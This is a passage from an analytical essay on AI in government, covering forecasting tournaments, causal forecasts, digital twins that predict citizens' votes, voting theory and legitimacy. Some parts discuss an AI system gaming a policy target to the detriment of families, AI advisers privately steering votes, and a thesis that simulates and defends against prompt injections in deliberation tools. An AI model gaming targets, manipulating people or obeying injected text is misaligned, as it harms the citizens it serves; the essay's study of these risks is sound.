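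Harford reports that a typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, an ordinary person 62.8, and a language model without special tuning just over 61. Perfect foresight would score 100 and answering "50%" to every question would score 50, so even the best forecasters, human or AI, are closer to guessing than to perfect foresight. Someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't.

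On 5 September 2026, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cups for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants answered questions such as whether an EU country or American state would restrict data centres and how much Brent crude oil would cost. The winning program's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, whereas the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government.

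Some of these comparisons may make AI look better than it is. The people who enter the Metaculus Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters answered different questions from the AI models, in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally collaborate and update, and research shows that teams do better. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute concedes that the comparison is old and plans to run a new one.

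AI systems may also do well partly by copying market estimates. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and the AI can see the current estimate. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, checked the forecasters with enough results as of 11 August and found that none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten those prices. Matching a market is still useful because its price combines what many people know, but most bills that a parliament considers have no market for the AI to copy.

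### From forecasts to policies

A finance minister considering a higher top rate of tax needs conditional forecasts of what will happen if she raises it and if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts expected AI to improve gradually, but thought it was still worse than the top superforecasters.

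Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead the minister. Suppose the chance that tax revenue falls next year is as follows:

| | If she raises the rate | If she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Recession | 60% | 70% |
| No recession | 10% | 20% |

Raising the rate reduces the risk by 10 percentage points whether or not there is a recession. But suppose that recessions occur in half of all years, and that governments raise the rate in 80% of recession years and 20% of other years. Then 80% of the years with a tax rise are recession years, and revenue falls in

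0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

of them. Only 20% of the years without a tax rise are recession years, so revenue falls in

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%

of those. A forecaster who answered the conditional question correctly would say that revenue is more likely to fall if the rate goes up. The minister might conclude that she should leave it alone, which would be a mistake, because recessions cause both the tax rises and the falls in revenue.

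She needs a causal forecast, which compares the two choices in the same circumstances. AI could have an advantage here. One approach is to make a separate forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but fairly easy for an AI. Astral Codex Ten says that at least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

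Many policies also last much longer than a forecasting competition. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, whereas a pension reform may take forty years to show its full effects. Hindustan Times notes that competent AI forecasters are too new to have been tested rigorously over several years. Past patterns are also less reliable when circumstances change. Sætra mentions that many models trained on normal behaviour performed poorly during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

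Forecasting well and thinking of a good policy are also different skills, although Mantic's co-founder says that the most advanced models can now come up with their own questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that working out how to use accurate forecasts may be harder than producing them. Harford adds that officials benefit from making forecasts themselves, because it brings experts and decision makers together to think about what might happen. A ministry that bought all its forecasts would lose that practice and might become worse at judging the ones it bought.

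So the tournaments support part of Sætra's third premise. AI can now predict many short-term events about as well as very good human forecasters, at a fraction of the cost, and a government would be foolish to ignore that. But the tournaments provide little evidence that AI can tell which of two laws would work better.

### What a forecast leaves open

Suppose AI overcomes all these problems and can say exactly what two policies would do. Policy A would raise mean income by £400 a year but lower the income of the poorest tenth by £100. Policy B would raise mean income by £250 and the income of the poorest tenth by £150. If a government gives the change for the poorest tenth a weight of *w*, and the change in the mean a weight of 1 − *w*, the scores are

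Policy A: 400 × (1 − *w*) − 100 × *w* = 400 − 500*w*

Policy B: 250 × (1 − *w*) + 150 × *w* = 250 − 100*w*

A wins if *w* is below 0.375 and B wins if it is above. The government has to choose *w* itself, because *w* describes how much it cares and the forecast only predicts what would happen. A better forecast could still change the decision. If it showed that A would cost the poorest tenth only £50, the dividing line would move to about 0.43, and a government that had already chosen a weight of 0.4 would switch from B to A.

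This fits Sætra's division of labour, in which people would set the weight and AI would find the policy. But a real tax reform affects far more than two outcomes. With twenty, people would have to agree on nineteen weights, since the last one follows from the others. Some people would also reject weighting altogether. For example, someone who believes the poorest should never lose out would rule out policy A however much it raised the average.

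Arandjelović (2021), in *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, firmly rejects letting AI make laws, at least unless it becomes sentient. He argues that value judgements run through every stage of a political decision and that nobody can turn them into formal rules, partly because people's own beliefs are inconsistent. He holds this view even though he thinks most voters lack the understanding that political decisions require and wants to replace democracy with a system that is only partly democratic.

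One reply is that AI could be open about these judgements. It could tell parliament that A is better if *w* is below 0.375, and let members argue about whether it is. That would be more honest than much of the economic advice governments get now. But parliament would still make the decision, so this is a better argument for consulting AI than for handing it power. A more ambitious reply is that AI could work out the weights from what citizens want, but that raises other problems.

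### Targets, local knowledge and bias

An AI system may hit the target people give it without achieving what they wanted. Suppose a government tells its AI to raise the recorded income of the poorest tenth. The AI could replace free school meals and bus passes worth £800 to a family with £500 in cash. The family's recorded income would rise by £500, but the family would be £300 worse off. Human officials do this sort of thing too, and a government can respond by counting the meals and bus passes as income. But a system that searches more policies than any official could will probably find more of these loopholes, so better optimisation can make a badly chosen target more dangerous.

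People can also game a system's rules, for instance by moving income into whatever form is taxed least. Sætra suggests this is harder if nobody knows exactly how the system works. That may be true, but it would also be harder for honest taxpayers to plan.

Another objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can gather everything that individuals know about their own affairs. A café owner might close on Mondays if her tax bill rose, but she has never written this down and may not think about it until the bill arrives. More computing power doesn't help with information that nobody has recorded. Sætra answers that broad participation in designing the system could bring in some of this knowledge. The objection also applies to human finance ministers, who know no more about the café than the AI does. It is therefore mainly a reason to leave more decisions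 to individuals and markets, rather than to prefer human planners to AI.

The objection that policies rarely have a clear test of success is harder to answer. The people who found the decision box knew it worked because they had tested it rigorously, but feedback on something like income tax is so slow and unclear that it isn't obvious how they could have done so. The duty to consult the system depends on proof that it is better, and there is no such proof where nobody can tell good results from bad. Defenders of AI might reply that nobody could then tell whether the system had done harm either, but they would be conceding that the proof is missing, which weakens their case more than it weakens the objection.

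Governments could make some progress by testing policies in a few places first, as engineers do with traffic lights. This would work for some welfare rules or job-training schemes, but not for a national currency or a war.

Models may also be politically biased. Sætra says that problems with training data could lead algorithms to favour particular ideologies, and that systems tend to reflect their creators' values. He leaves this problem out of his defence, and the decision box lets him do so. In practice, bias could enter long before anyone chooses a policy. If a model has learned mostly from economists who think that high taxes discourage work, it may predict that a proposed tax would greatly reduce hours worked. Officials would then reject the tax because of a forecast that seemed politically neutral.

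Sætra rightly points out that human experts are biased too, so the AI's bias should be compared with theirs. Politicians with opposite biases check each other, while a single system used by every department would make the same mistake everywhere. A government could reduce this risk by using several systems from different developers and looking for differences in their recommendations, although systems trained on similar data may share biases.

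### Can machines make moral judgements?

Some critics think that AI shouldn't make policy, however good its results, because machines lack compassion, wisdom or any real grasp of right and wrong. Sætra considers a very broad version of this objection, that computers should not make decisions that affect people's lives and well-being. He shows that it would rule out far too much, including software that helps detect financial fraud and even a car's automatic brake assistance.

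That defeats the broad version but leaves a narrower one. Brake assistance serves a purpose the driver already has, whereas setting a tax means deciding whose interests take priority. Someone could accept brake assistance and still insist that only a moral agent, a being that can act morally and answer for its actions, should set taxes.

Sætra has several replies that apply to the narrower version too. One is that a machine may not need morality of its own if it can reliably follow an ethical code that people give it. This works as long as the code covers the case. Suppose a benefits rule cuts off anyone who misses two appointments, and a claimant misses both because she is in hospital. A machine that only followed the rule would cut her off, even though a decent official would see that the rule was never meant for her.

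A modern language model can explain why it would be cruel to penalise the woman in hospital, even without being given a rule about hospitals. In 2020 it was natural to think of machines as following rules. Modern models also weaken Arandjelović's argument, since developers train them on examples and don't have to reduce moral judgement to a formula first. But without a formula, it is difficult to check what a model has learned. It may handle the hospital case well and go wrong in another that seems just as easy to people.

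Sætra also argues that if machines can't be moral, they can't be immoral either, so power won't corrupt them. A tax system that has no desires of its own would have no reason to take bribes. But it could still serve a corrupt owner, and it would never refuse an order out of conscience, as officials sometimes do. Sætra fairly points out that nobody tests human politicians for morality before they take office. Voters do learn something about politicians' characters, however, and can assume that a politician feels roughly what other people feel about hunger or the loss of a child, which they can't assume about a machine.

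Sætra ultimately treats the moral objection as a question about who is responsible for the machine's decisions. Responsibility is part of the objection, but a critic could know exactly whom to blame for a cruel decision and still think a machine should not have made it.

### Compared with actual governments

Sætra claims only that rule by AI might be better than what people have now, not that it would be ideal. It is therefore fair to compare AI with actual ministers, who have limited time, depend on experts whose reasoning they can't always follow, and have elections to win. If an AI system made fewer and smaller mistakes than they do, its remaining flaws would not be a good reason to reject it.

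But the same standard applies to AI. The decision box has a perfect record and no owner, while a real system would come from a company, run on incomplete data and pursue a hastily written target. It would also have to do better than governments that use AI themselves. If ministers can get the same forecasts for a few dollars, handing over the decision has to bring some further benefit. One possible benefit is that ministers could no longer ignore good advice for selfish reasons, but they would also be unable to reject bad advice.

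Governments could begin to find out how these effects balance without giving up any power. Before each budget, a finance ministry could publish its own forecasts and those of several AI systems for every option it is considering. Years later, anyone could check which forecasts were closest for the option the government chose, and whether ministers had improved on the AI systems' advice when they departed from it. The record couldn't show for certain what the rejected options would have done, but it would be far better evidence about policymaking than a forecasting cup.

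## Machines that infer and combine citizens' preferences

A government with a perfect forecast would still have to decide which outcomes matter most. One proposal is to learn this from citizens. Software would predict what each person wants, much as a film service predicts what each viewer will watch, and then combine the predictions into a policy. This is the form of AI policymaking closest to the recommender systems people already use, so the argument from personal choice should be strongest here.

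### A senator for every citizen

In *Augmented Democracy*, a page of answers to questions about his TED talk, the physicist César Hidalgo writes that Netflix and Spotify already use a simple virtual representation of each user to choose films and songs. He wants citizens to have similar representatives in politics.

In the talk, Hidalgo argues that a shortage of attention holds back direct democracy. In a single Congress, the US House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, far more than anyone with a job could study. A digital twin could read them all. Each citizen would train one on her reading habits, social media activity or answers to psychological tests, using a prediction algorithm she picked from an open market. She would check how her twin was voting, and could either make it ask her before every vote or delegate the decisions to it by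 leaving it on autopilot.

At first the twins would vote on bills written by politicians. Later, Hidalgo suggests, an algorithm could draft laws designed to win a chosen level of approval. In Lechterman's account of the proposal, the bots also negotiate with one another to design the laws. Hidalgo imagines a senate with as many members as there are citizens, but his plans are more cautious. He proposes unofficial experiments with no legal force. Writing before the current generation of language models, he said the technology wasn't ready to produce competent twins.

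Lechterman objects that the proposal treats politicians as a mechanism for processing preferences. Politicians may also know more about policy than most citizens, or know whom to ask, and their specialising leaves everyone else free to do other work. He accepts that personal bots might reduce some inequalities, but direct democracy, automated or not, may favour people with more education, free time and motivation. For example, a retired lawyer could correct her twin every evening, while a nurse on night shifts might never look at hers. Twins that learned from data people produce anyway would take less of their time but rely on worse evidence.

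### Votes from everyday data

Jamie Susskind's "data democracy", from his 2018 book *Future Politics*, relies on that kind of evidence. As Lechterman describes it, a central system would collect records of people's travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates, and combine them into a detailed and constantly updated picture of public opinion. Susskind imagines politicians using this picture when they make laws. Lechterman considers a further step, in which a computer matches the preferences to facts about the country and carries out policies itself.

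As with films, people's everyday behaviour often doesn't reflect their considered preferences. Lechterman adds that even a system that could identify considered preferences would face a problem, because some people, on full reflection, still want to dominate or abuse others. He asks whether data democracy should treat those wishes equally. Elections count them too, but elected representatives can refuse to act on them, while a system that only satisfied preferences would have no grounds for refusing.

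A more basic difficulty is that people rarely have laws in mind when they decide what to buy or where to go. Suppose the schoolteacher buys a lot of petrol because no bus goes near her school. Her purchases are equally consistent with opposing a higher fuel tax and with supporting one that would pay for a bus. If purchases counted as political opinions, people would also have a reason to change what they bought, which would make the data less reliable even as evidence of what they like to buy.

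### Building and testing a digital twin

To build a twin from a language model, researchers collect information about a person and either include it in the prompt or train the model further on it. They then ask the model how that person would answer a new question and compare its answer with the person's own.

Hidalgo helped run an early test of his idea, published in 2024. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), describes how 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details such as their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds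 of details.

The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also compared the models with a simple rule that everyone prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side. When left-wing volunteers chose between one of Lula's policies and one that wasn't in his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule can't do. This supports Hidalgo's claim that software could represent people's views in more detail than a party does.

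But these twins were hardly personal, because the models had no earlier choices from the people whose answers they predicted. Two people with the same description would have had the same twin. All six models were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for non-graduates, even after the researchers balanced the numbers of each group in the training data.

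Newer models have the same sort of problem. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how people voted in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. They described each voter by race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and compared the predictions with the votes that the same people had reported in a national survey. For 2020, with 5,141 voters, Claude was right about 84.8% of them and Llama about 85.8%. The errors in the predicted Democratic share were as follows:

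| Voters in 2020 | Claude's error, in percentage points | Llama's error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Men | 10.6 too low | 2.7 too low |
| People with no more than a high school education | 10.8 too low | 6.3 too low |
| Native Americans (only 89 people) | 13.5 too high | 13.6 too high |
| Black voters | Within 1 | Within 1 |

Both models exaggerated real differences between groups. American men are somewhat more likely than women to vote Republican, but the gap in Claude's predictions was about three times the real one. When Qi and colleagues gave Claude only a voter's gender, it predicted that every man would vote one way and every woman the other.

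Asking again didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer five times out of five for more than 99% of voters. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community didn't help either, and roughly doubled its error for Native Americans in 2020. Leaving gender out of the descriptions reduced Claude's largest error for men and women by 42%, with no significant loss of accuracy. But leaving out race increased the error, and put Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters 18.5 points too low. So removing personal information doesn't always make a twin fairer. Somebody has to test the effect of each detail, and the results may differ for the next model or election.

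More detailed information about each person might stop the stereotyping. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin", then compared people with their twins on 164 new measures in 19 studies. They scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one-sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

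| What the model had | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question, but no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation measures how well the twins' answers match the differences between people, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. The 500 answers improved it a little but barely affected accuracy. Correlations were lower still on political questions, and accuracy was higher for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. The researchers tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without doing better overall. The twins' answers were also skewed in particular directions. For example, they showed more willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare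 for everyone than the answers of the people they represented. A tax system would have to get this kind of question right.

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which used two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from these interviews scored 0.83 on questions from a long-running social survey, against 0.74 for twins built from demographics alone. The score is the twin's accuracy divided by how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the twin matches 66% of them, it scores about 0.83. This adjustment is reasonable because a twin can't be expected to match people's answers more often than they repeat them. But Peng and colleagues point out that the data aren't public,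 and that the result is hard to judge without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

### Accurate twins and the wrong result

Twins that predict citizens' votes with about 85% accuracy can still get the result wrong. Suppose that 520 of 1,000 citizens favour a law and 480 oppose it, and that their twins get supporters right 80% of the time and opponents right 90% of the time. On average, the twins would cast 464 votes for the law and 536 against it.

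| | Twin votes for | Twin votes against |
|---|---|---|
| 520 supporters | 416 | 104 |
| 480 opponents | 48 | 432 |
| Total | 464 | 536 |

The twins' predictions are correct for 848 people, or 84.8%, the same as Claude's accuracy for the 2020 election. But they include only 464 votes in favour, so a law that most people want fails.

The result depends on how the errors are split between supporters and opponents. If the twins had been right about 84.8% of each side, they would have reported about 514 votes in favour, and the law would still have passed, by a smaller margin. But if they had misjudged only supporters, 21 errors would have reversed the result, even with 97.9% accuracy. High accuracy preserves the result only when the vote isn't close or the errors roughly cancel out, and Qi and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't cancel out within groups.

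Someone who knew the error rates could correct the total. If *s* is the true share of citizens in favour, the share of twins in favour is 0.8 × *s* + 0.1 × (1 − *s*). Setting this equal to 0.464 gives the correct value, *s* = 0.52. But the error rates may be different for every law. To measure them, the government would have to ask a random sample of citizens what they think of this one, and that sample would give an estimate of public opinion without any twins. The correction also doesn't help the 152 people whose twins voted against their wishes.

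Twins may still usefully supplement a survey. Gudiño-Rosero tested how well a random sample of the Brazilian volunteers reproduced the popularity of each policy among all 267. A 5% sample accounted for about 30% of the variation in popularity, and adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. Since the 5% sample was just 13 people, a normal opinion poll would probably gain much less.

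Another modest use is to stand in for people who don't vote. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes models that learn absent voters' preferences from their past votes. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) reports tests with more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 scenarios, including participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money. Voting methods designed to represent more residents among the winning projects withstood the simulated voters' errors better than majority voting did. One likely reason is that a budget can fund several projects, so the result doesn't depend on whether one option gets more than 50%, as it does when a law is put to a vote.

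### Perfect knowledge without a winner

Suppose instead that the twins are never wrong. A government has some money to spare, and they report exactly how three citizens rank three ways of using it:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Schools | Hospitals | Tax cut |
| Nurse | Hospitals | Tax cut | Schools |
| Café owner | Tax cut | Schools | Hospitals |

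The teacher and the café owner prefer schools to hospitals. The teacher and the nurse prefer hospitals to a tax cut. But the nurse and the café owner prefer a tax cut to schools. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so no option is the majority's choice. This is a Condorcet cycle, named after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who described it.

The government could hold the votes in sequence, but then whoever sets the order picks the winner. If the first vote is between schools and hospitals, schools win and then lose to the tax cut. If the first vote is between hospitals and the tax cut, hospitals win and then lose to schools. A computer can run either sequence instantly, but it can't determine from the citizens' preferences which one to run.

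The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the whole society while also meeting three conditions that seem reasonable. The first is that if everyone prefers one option to another, society does too. The second is that society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. The third is that no single person's preferences always prevail.

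Majority voting between pairs fails because it can produce a cycle, but other methods have different flaws. Suppose five citizens award two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. Three of them rank a tax cut first, then schools, then cheaper bus fares. The other two rank schools first, then bus fares, then the tax cut. Schools get seven points, the tax cut six and bus fares two, so schools win. If the government drops bus fares from the list, the tax cut wins by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about either. An official could therefore change the result by adding an option that had no chance of winning.

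Ratings avoid Arrow's theorem because it applies to rankings, but someone still has to decide how to weigh one person's dislike against other people's enjoyment, as with the shared playlist. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their ratings.

These problems are no worse for computers than for parliaments, so they aren't an argument for keeping AI out. But "give people what they want" is an incomplete instruction, because somebody has to choose the voting rule, the options and sometimes their order, and two defensible choices can produce different laws from the same preferences. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a handbook, mentions research on using AI to design voting rules that reflect past patterns, people's satisfaction and human values. The choice then falls to whoever defines satisfaction, and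 the introduction acknowledges that there is no established science of what a society should optimise.

### Preferences that form through argument

The twins described so far only have to discover and combine preferences that already exist. Critics of both Hidalgo and Susskind doubt that political preferences already exist in this way. Lechterman explains that many democratic theorists think people work out what they want partly by giving each other reasons in public, which helps them separate prejudices and mistakes from what they really value.

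Suppose the teacher wants the council to close the road outside her school to cars. At a public meeting, a neighbour whose father needs care explains that his carers drive along it every evening. The teacher hadn't thought of this, and suggests closing the road only when children are arriving or leaving. A twin trained on her earlier answers would have voted for a full closure. That might have matched her view on the morning of the meeting, but without the meeting, the better option might never have occurred to anyone.

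In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) criticize existing projects for treating preferences as fixed by extrapolating from an initial survey. Developers could address this by asking people again. Lazar and Manuali also object that twins give people no chance to change their minds by engaging with someone who disagrees with them. They think such exchanges are valuable in themselves as well as for the better opinions they produce, so more frequent surveys wouldn't replace them. *Fair Compromises in Participatory Budgeting* (2025) similarly warns that software that recommends votes based on people's past preferences can discount their capacity to change and grow.

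Hidalgo answers that a "congress of avatars" could start debates rather than replace them. If a newspaper reported that twins would pass a wealth tax that parliament had rejected, people might well argue about it more. This is a good defence of the unofficial experiments he proposes, but a weaker one of twins whose votes count, because people who let their twins vote unsupervised would have little reason to attend the meeting.

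But the comparison should be with real debate, much of which is poor. Hidalgo says that few proposals on Madrid's online participation site get more than a few dozen votes, in a city of millions. Pournaras and colleagues summarise Sharoff's observation that deliberation often favours people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument. A twin might represent the nurse on night shifts better than a meeting she can't attend, though it still couldn't convey anything about her life that she had never told the twin.

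### AI that helps people deliberate

AI can also support a debate between people instead of predicting its outcome. Polis, an online platform, lets participants write short statements and anonymously agree or disagree with other people's. It then identifies statements that attract wide agreement. Lazar and Manuali describe the Recursive Public project, which used Polis to gather views on AI policy. A language model summarised the arguments and grouped similar ones. The project produced a list of priorities and then guidelines on one of them.

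Other systems, such as generative social choice, developed by Fish and colleagues, write new statements. Participants give their opinions in their own words and evaluate a set of statements. A language model uses these responses to draft further statements and predict how much each participant would support them. An algorithm then picks a short list that represents the group. If 100 people are to get five statements, for example, any 20 who share a view are entitled to one of them. In an exercise on abortion policy, 84% of participants said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

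Lazar and Manuali place the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, in the same category. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), a successor to Fish and colleagues' work, provides mathematical guarantees of proportional representation that depend explicitly on how accurately the language model answers questions about the participants. Systematic errors like those Qi and colleagues found would therefore weaken these guarantees.

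The people in these exercises can read the statement and reject it, which is a large advantage over a prediction they never see. But Lazar and Manuali consider the record of language models in deliberation mixed. Summaries make it easier for governments to use what the public tells them, but when researchers had models summarise comments sent to a US government agency, the models often changed the meaning in subtle but significant ways. Models can also miss rare but important points, such as a warning from a small group that a policy would seriously harm it. These findings come from models now more than two years old, and newer ones may do better, but Lazar and Manuali's complaint that researchers seldom measure whether a summary is faithful enough for democratic use applies to newer models too.

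They also doubt that agreement on a statement shows much. The statement may be vague enough to hide the disagreement, and volunteers in a low-stakes experiment are probably more willing to compromise than people whose taxes are about to rise. Nearly the whole country could support "everyone should pay a fair share", for example, but that would not help anyone set a tax rate. And if a model's statement decided the matter, the losing side could not check the result as they could by recounting votes, because the model might produce a different statement the next time.

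High stakes would also give people a reason to cheat. Gudiño-Rosero simulated prompt injections, which are contributions written to manipulate the model, in data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the United Kingdom. The simulated attackers tried to amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect the consensus. The thesis also tests defences against these attacks. A speaker can try to dominate a public meeting too, but everyone in the room can see it.

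Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should be kept well clear of formal democratic decisions but could strengthen the informal debate around them. The council considering the road closure could follow this advice quite easily by using AI to summarise residents' comments, publishing the originals beside the summary, inviting corrections, and then having its members vote as usual.

### When the adviser changes the answer

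A conversation with AI could help people form considered preferences as well as record the ones they already have. In *Democracy on Mars 3*, Tantum Collins imagines a personal voting adviser that asks about a voter's principles, explains the relevant research and points out contradictions. Someone who wants lower taxes and better public services would have to think about which matters more. The adviser would then suggest how to vote. In a more radical version, AI representatives would use what they had learned about citizens to write laws directly, so people would no longer be limited to the options on a ballot.

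Collins recognises that nobody has a clear test for where helping people resolve their contradictions ends and persuading them begins. Suppose one adviser asks the teacher whether she would accept larger classes to keep her taxes down, and she says no. Another asks whether she would pay £30 more a month for smaller classes, and she says no again. From her own answers, the first adviser could conclude that she puts schools before tax, and the second that she puts tax before schools.

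An AI adviser that changes only a few minds could decide a close vote. If 480 of 1,000 citizens favour a law and 520 oppose it, an adviser that changes the minds of 5% of the opponents moves 26 people and gives the law a majority of 506 to 494. That might be a good result if the adviser corrected a factual mistake, and a bad one if it left out half the arguments, but the vote total would not show which had happened. A biased newspaper can move votes too, but its readers can all see what it prints, whereas an adviser could give each citizen a different argument in private.

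People readily follow chatbots' advice on personal problems and puzzles, which gives some reason to worry that they would follow it on politics too. They may defend their political opinions more stubbornly, but a bad adviser is harder to expose when the question is whether someone prefers schools or tax cuts, because that question, unlike a puzzle, has no correct answer to check the advice against.

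Influence of this kind can also make a twin look more accurate than it is. Suppose a system predicts the views of 850 out of 1,000 people correctly, then shows each person its prediction with persuasive reasons. If a third of the 150 people it got wrong adopt the predicted view, the system will score 90% in a survey taken afterwards, although its predictions haven't improved. Hidalgo relies on citizens to correct their twins, but these 50 people would no longer see anything to correct.

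Researchers could detect some of this by recording people's opinions before any prediction or advice, then randomly assigning those people to advisers from different developers. If similar groups then held different views on tax, the advisers would have caused the difference. The experiment couldn't show which group was closer to what its members really wanted, because the only evidence of that would be what they said after talking to the adviser.

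## Could rule by AI be legitimate?

Suppose an AI system made better tax policy than parliament. Its taxes would pay for the same schools and hospitals, but discourage work less and leave fewer people poor. A schoolteacher could still ask what gives the system the right to take part of her salary. A burglar who gave her money to a hospital would have no such right, however well the hospital spent it. Some philosophers think good enough results could give a government this right, while others think it depends on how the government makes its decisions.

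### Results, procedures and mixtures of the two

If rule by AI reduces crime and poverty more than parliament does, instrumentalists have to count it as more legitimate. Danaher isn't sure that anybody is a pure instrumentalist. Proceduralists reply that people rarely know the ideal outcome in advance. They therefore look for virtues that a procedure has regardless of its outcome, such as allowing everyone affected to understand the decision and contribute to it.

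One argument for judging procedures is that people disagree about results. A bank can train a model to predict who will repay a loan because it has records of who did. *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (König and Wenzelburger 2026, written in 2020) points out that politics has no such record of right answers on abortion or redistribution. Citizens who disagree about these questions can still agree on rules for settling them. In a liberal democracy, the rules give everyone equal freedom to take part and guarantee that people can reopen past decisions.

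König and Wenzelburger conclude that machine learning is suited to pursuing goals people have already set, while democratic politics is largely a way of finding out what the goals should be. Language models can now discuss goals at length, unlike the systems König and Wenzelburger had in mind. But if two citizens disagree about whether inheritance tax is fair, a chatbot's opinion doesn't settle the matter any more than a third citizen's would.

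On a mixed view like Danaher's, very good results might make up for some loss of participation. The legitimacy of rule by AI would then depend on how much participation people would lose and what they would gain in return.

### From rule by the wise to rule by algorithm

Estlund worried that anyone who judges governments by their results may have to accept epistocracy. Danaher sets out the argument in four steps:

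1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and people should judge the legitimacy of public decision-making by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
3. If such people exist, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate if they have all or most of the power.
4. So in any society, decision-making is more likely to be legitimate if an elite with this knowledge holds power.

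Estlund rejects the conclusion because he thinks a government must be able to justify its procedures by reasons that citizens can understand and could not reasonably reject. An economist who predicts recessions very well by instinct may fail this test because she can't explain her predictions. Estlund also discusses the objection that extra votes for the educated would favour some social groups, whose members might share a bias. Sætra classes this objection under "the technocrats are people, too" and asks whether it still applies if the technocrats are computers.

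Danaher replaces the elite with algorithms. People may favour an algorithm for much the same reason that they might favour the wise. It works faster and more accurately than officials do and finds patterns they would miss, so it seems to have better access to good outcomes. His own argument is shorter:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
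3. So reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Even if the teacher has agreed to the use of every piece of data in her tax file, she may be unable to follow how the software gets from the file to her bill. A privacy law wouldn't help her with this, because it addresses the more familiar worry about hidden data collection. In 2014, for example, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about their customers for up to two years, because it seriously interfered with people's privacy.

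Danaher uses Amazon's warehouses to illustrate the problem. The software assigns each item to any free space, so a book may sit next to a saucepan, and plots a route for the worker who collects an order. Everyone understands that the purpose is to save space and time, but nobody could find the book without the software. He fears that public decisions could also become impossible for anyone to follow as more systems are added to simple ones that officials understand.

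Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than what a system is for, because a government that respects them as equals must let them examine the factors behind its decisions, though not every line of code. If the tax office tells the teacher only that its software finds likely tax evaders, she can't tell whether it picked her because she filed her return late or because of where she lives. She might accept one of those reasons and have good grounds to object to the other.

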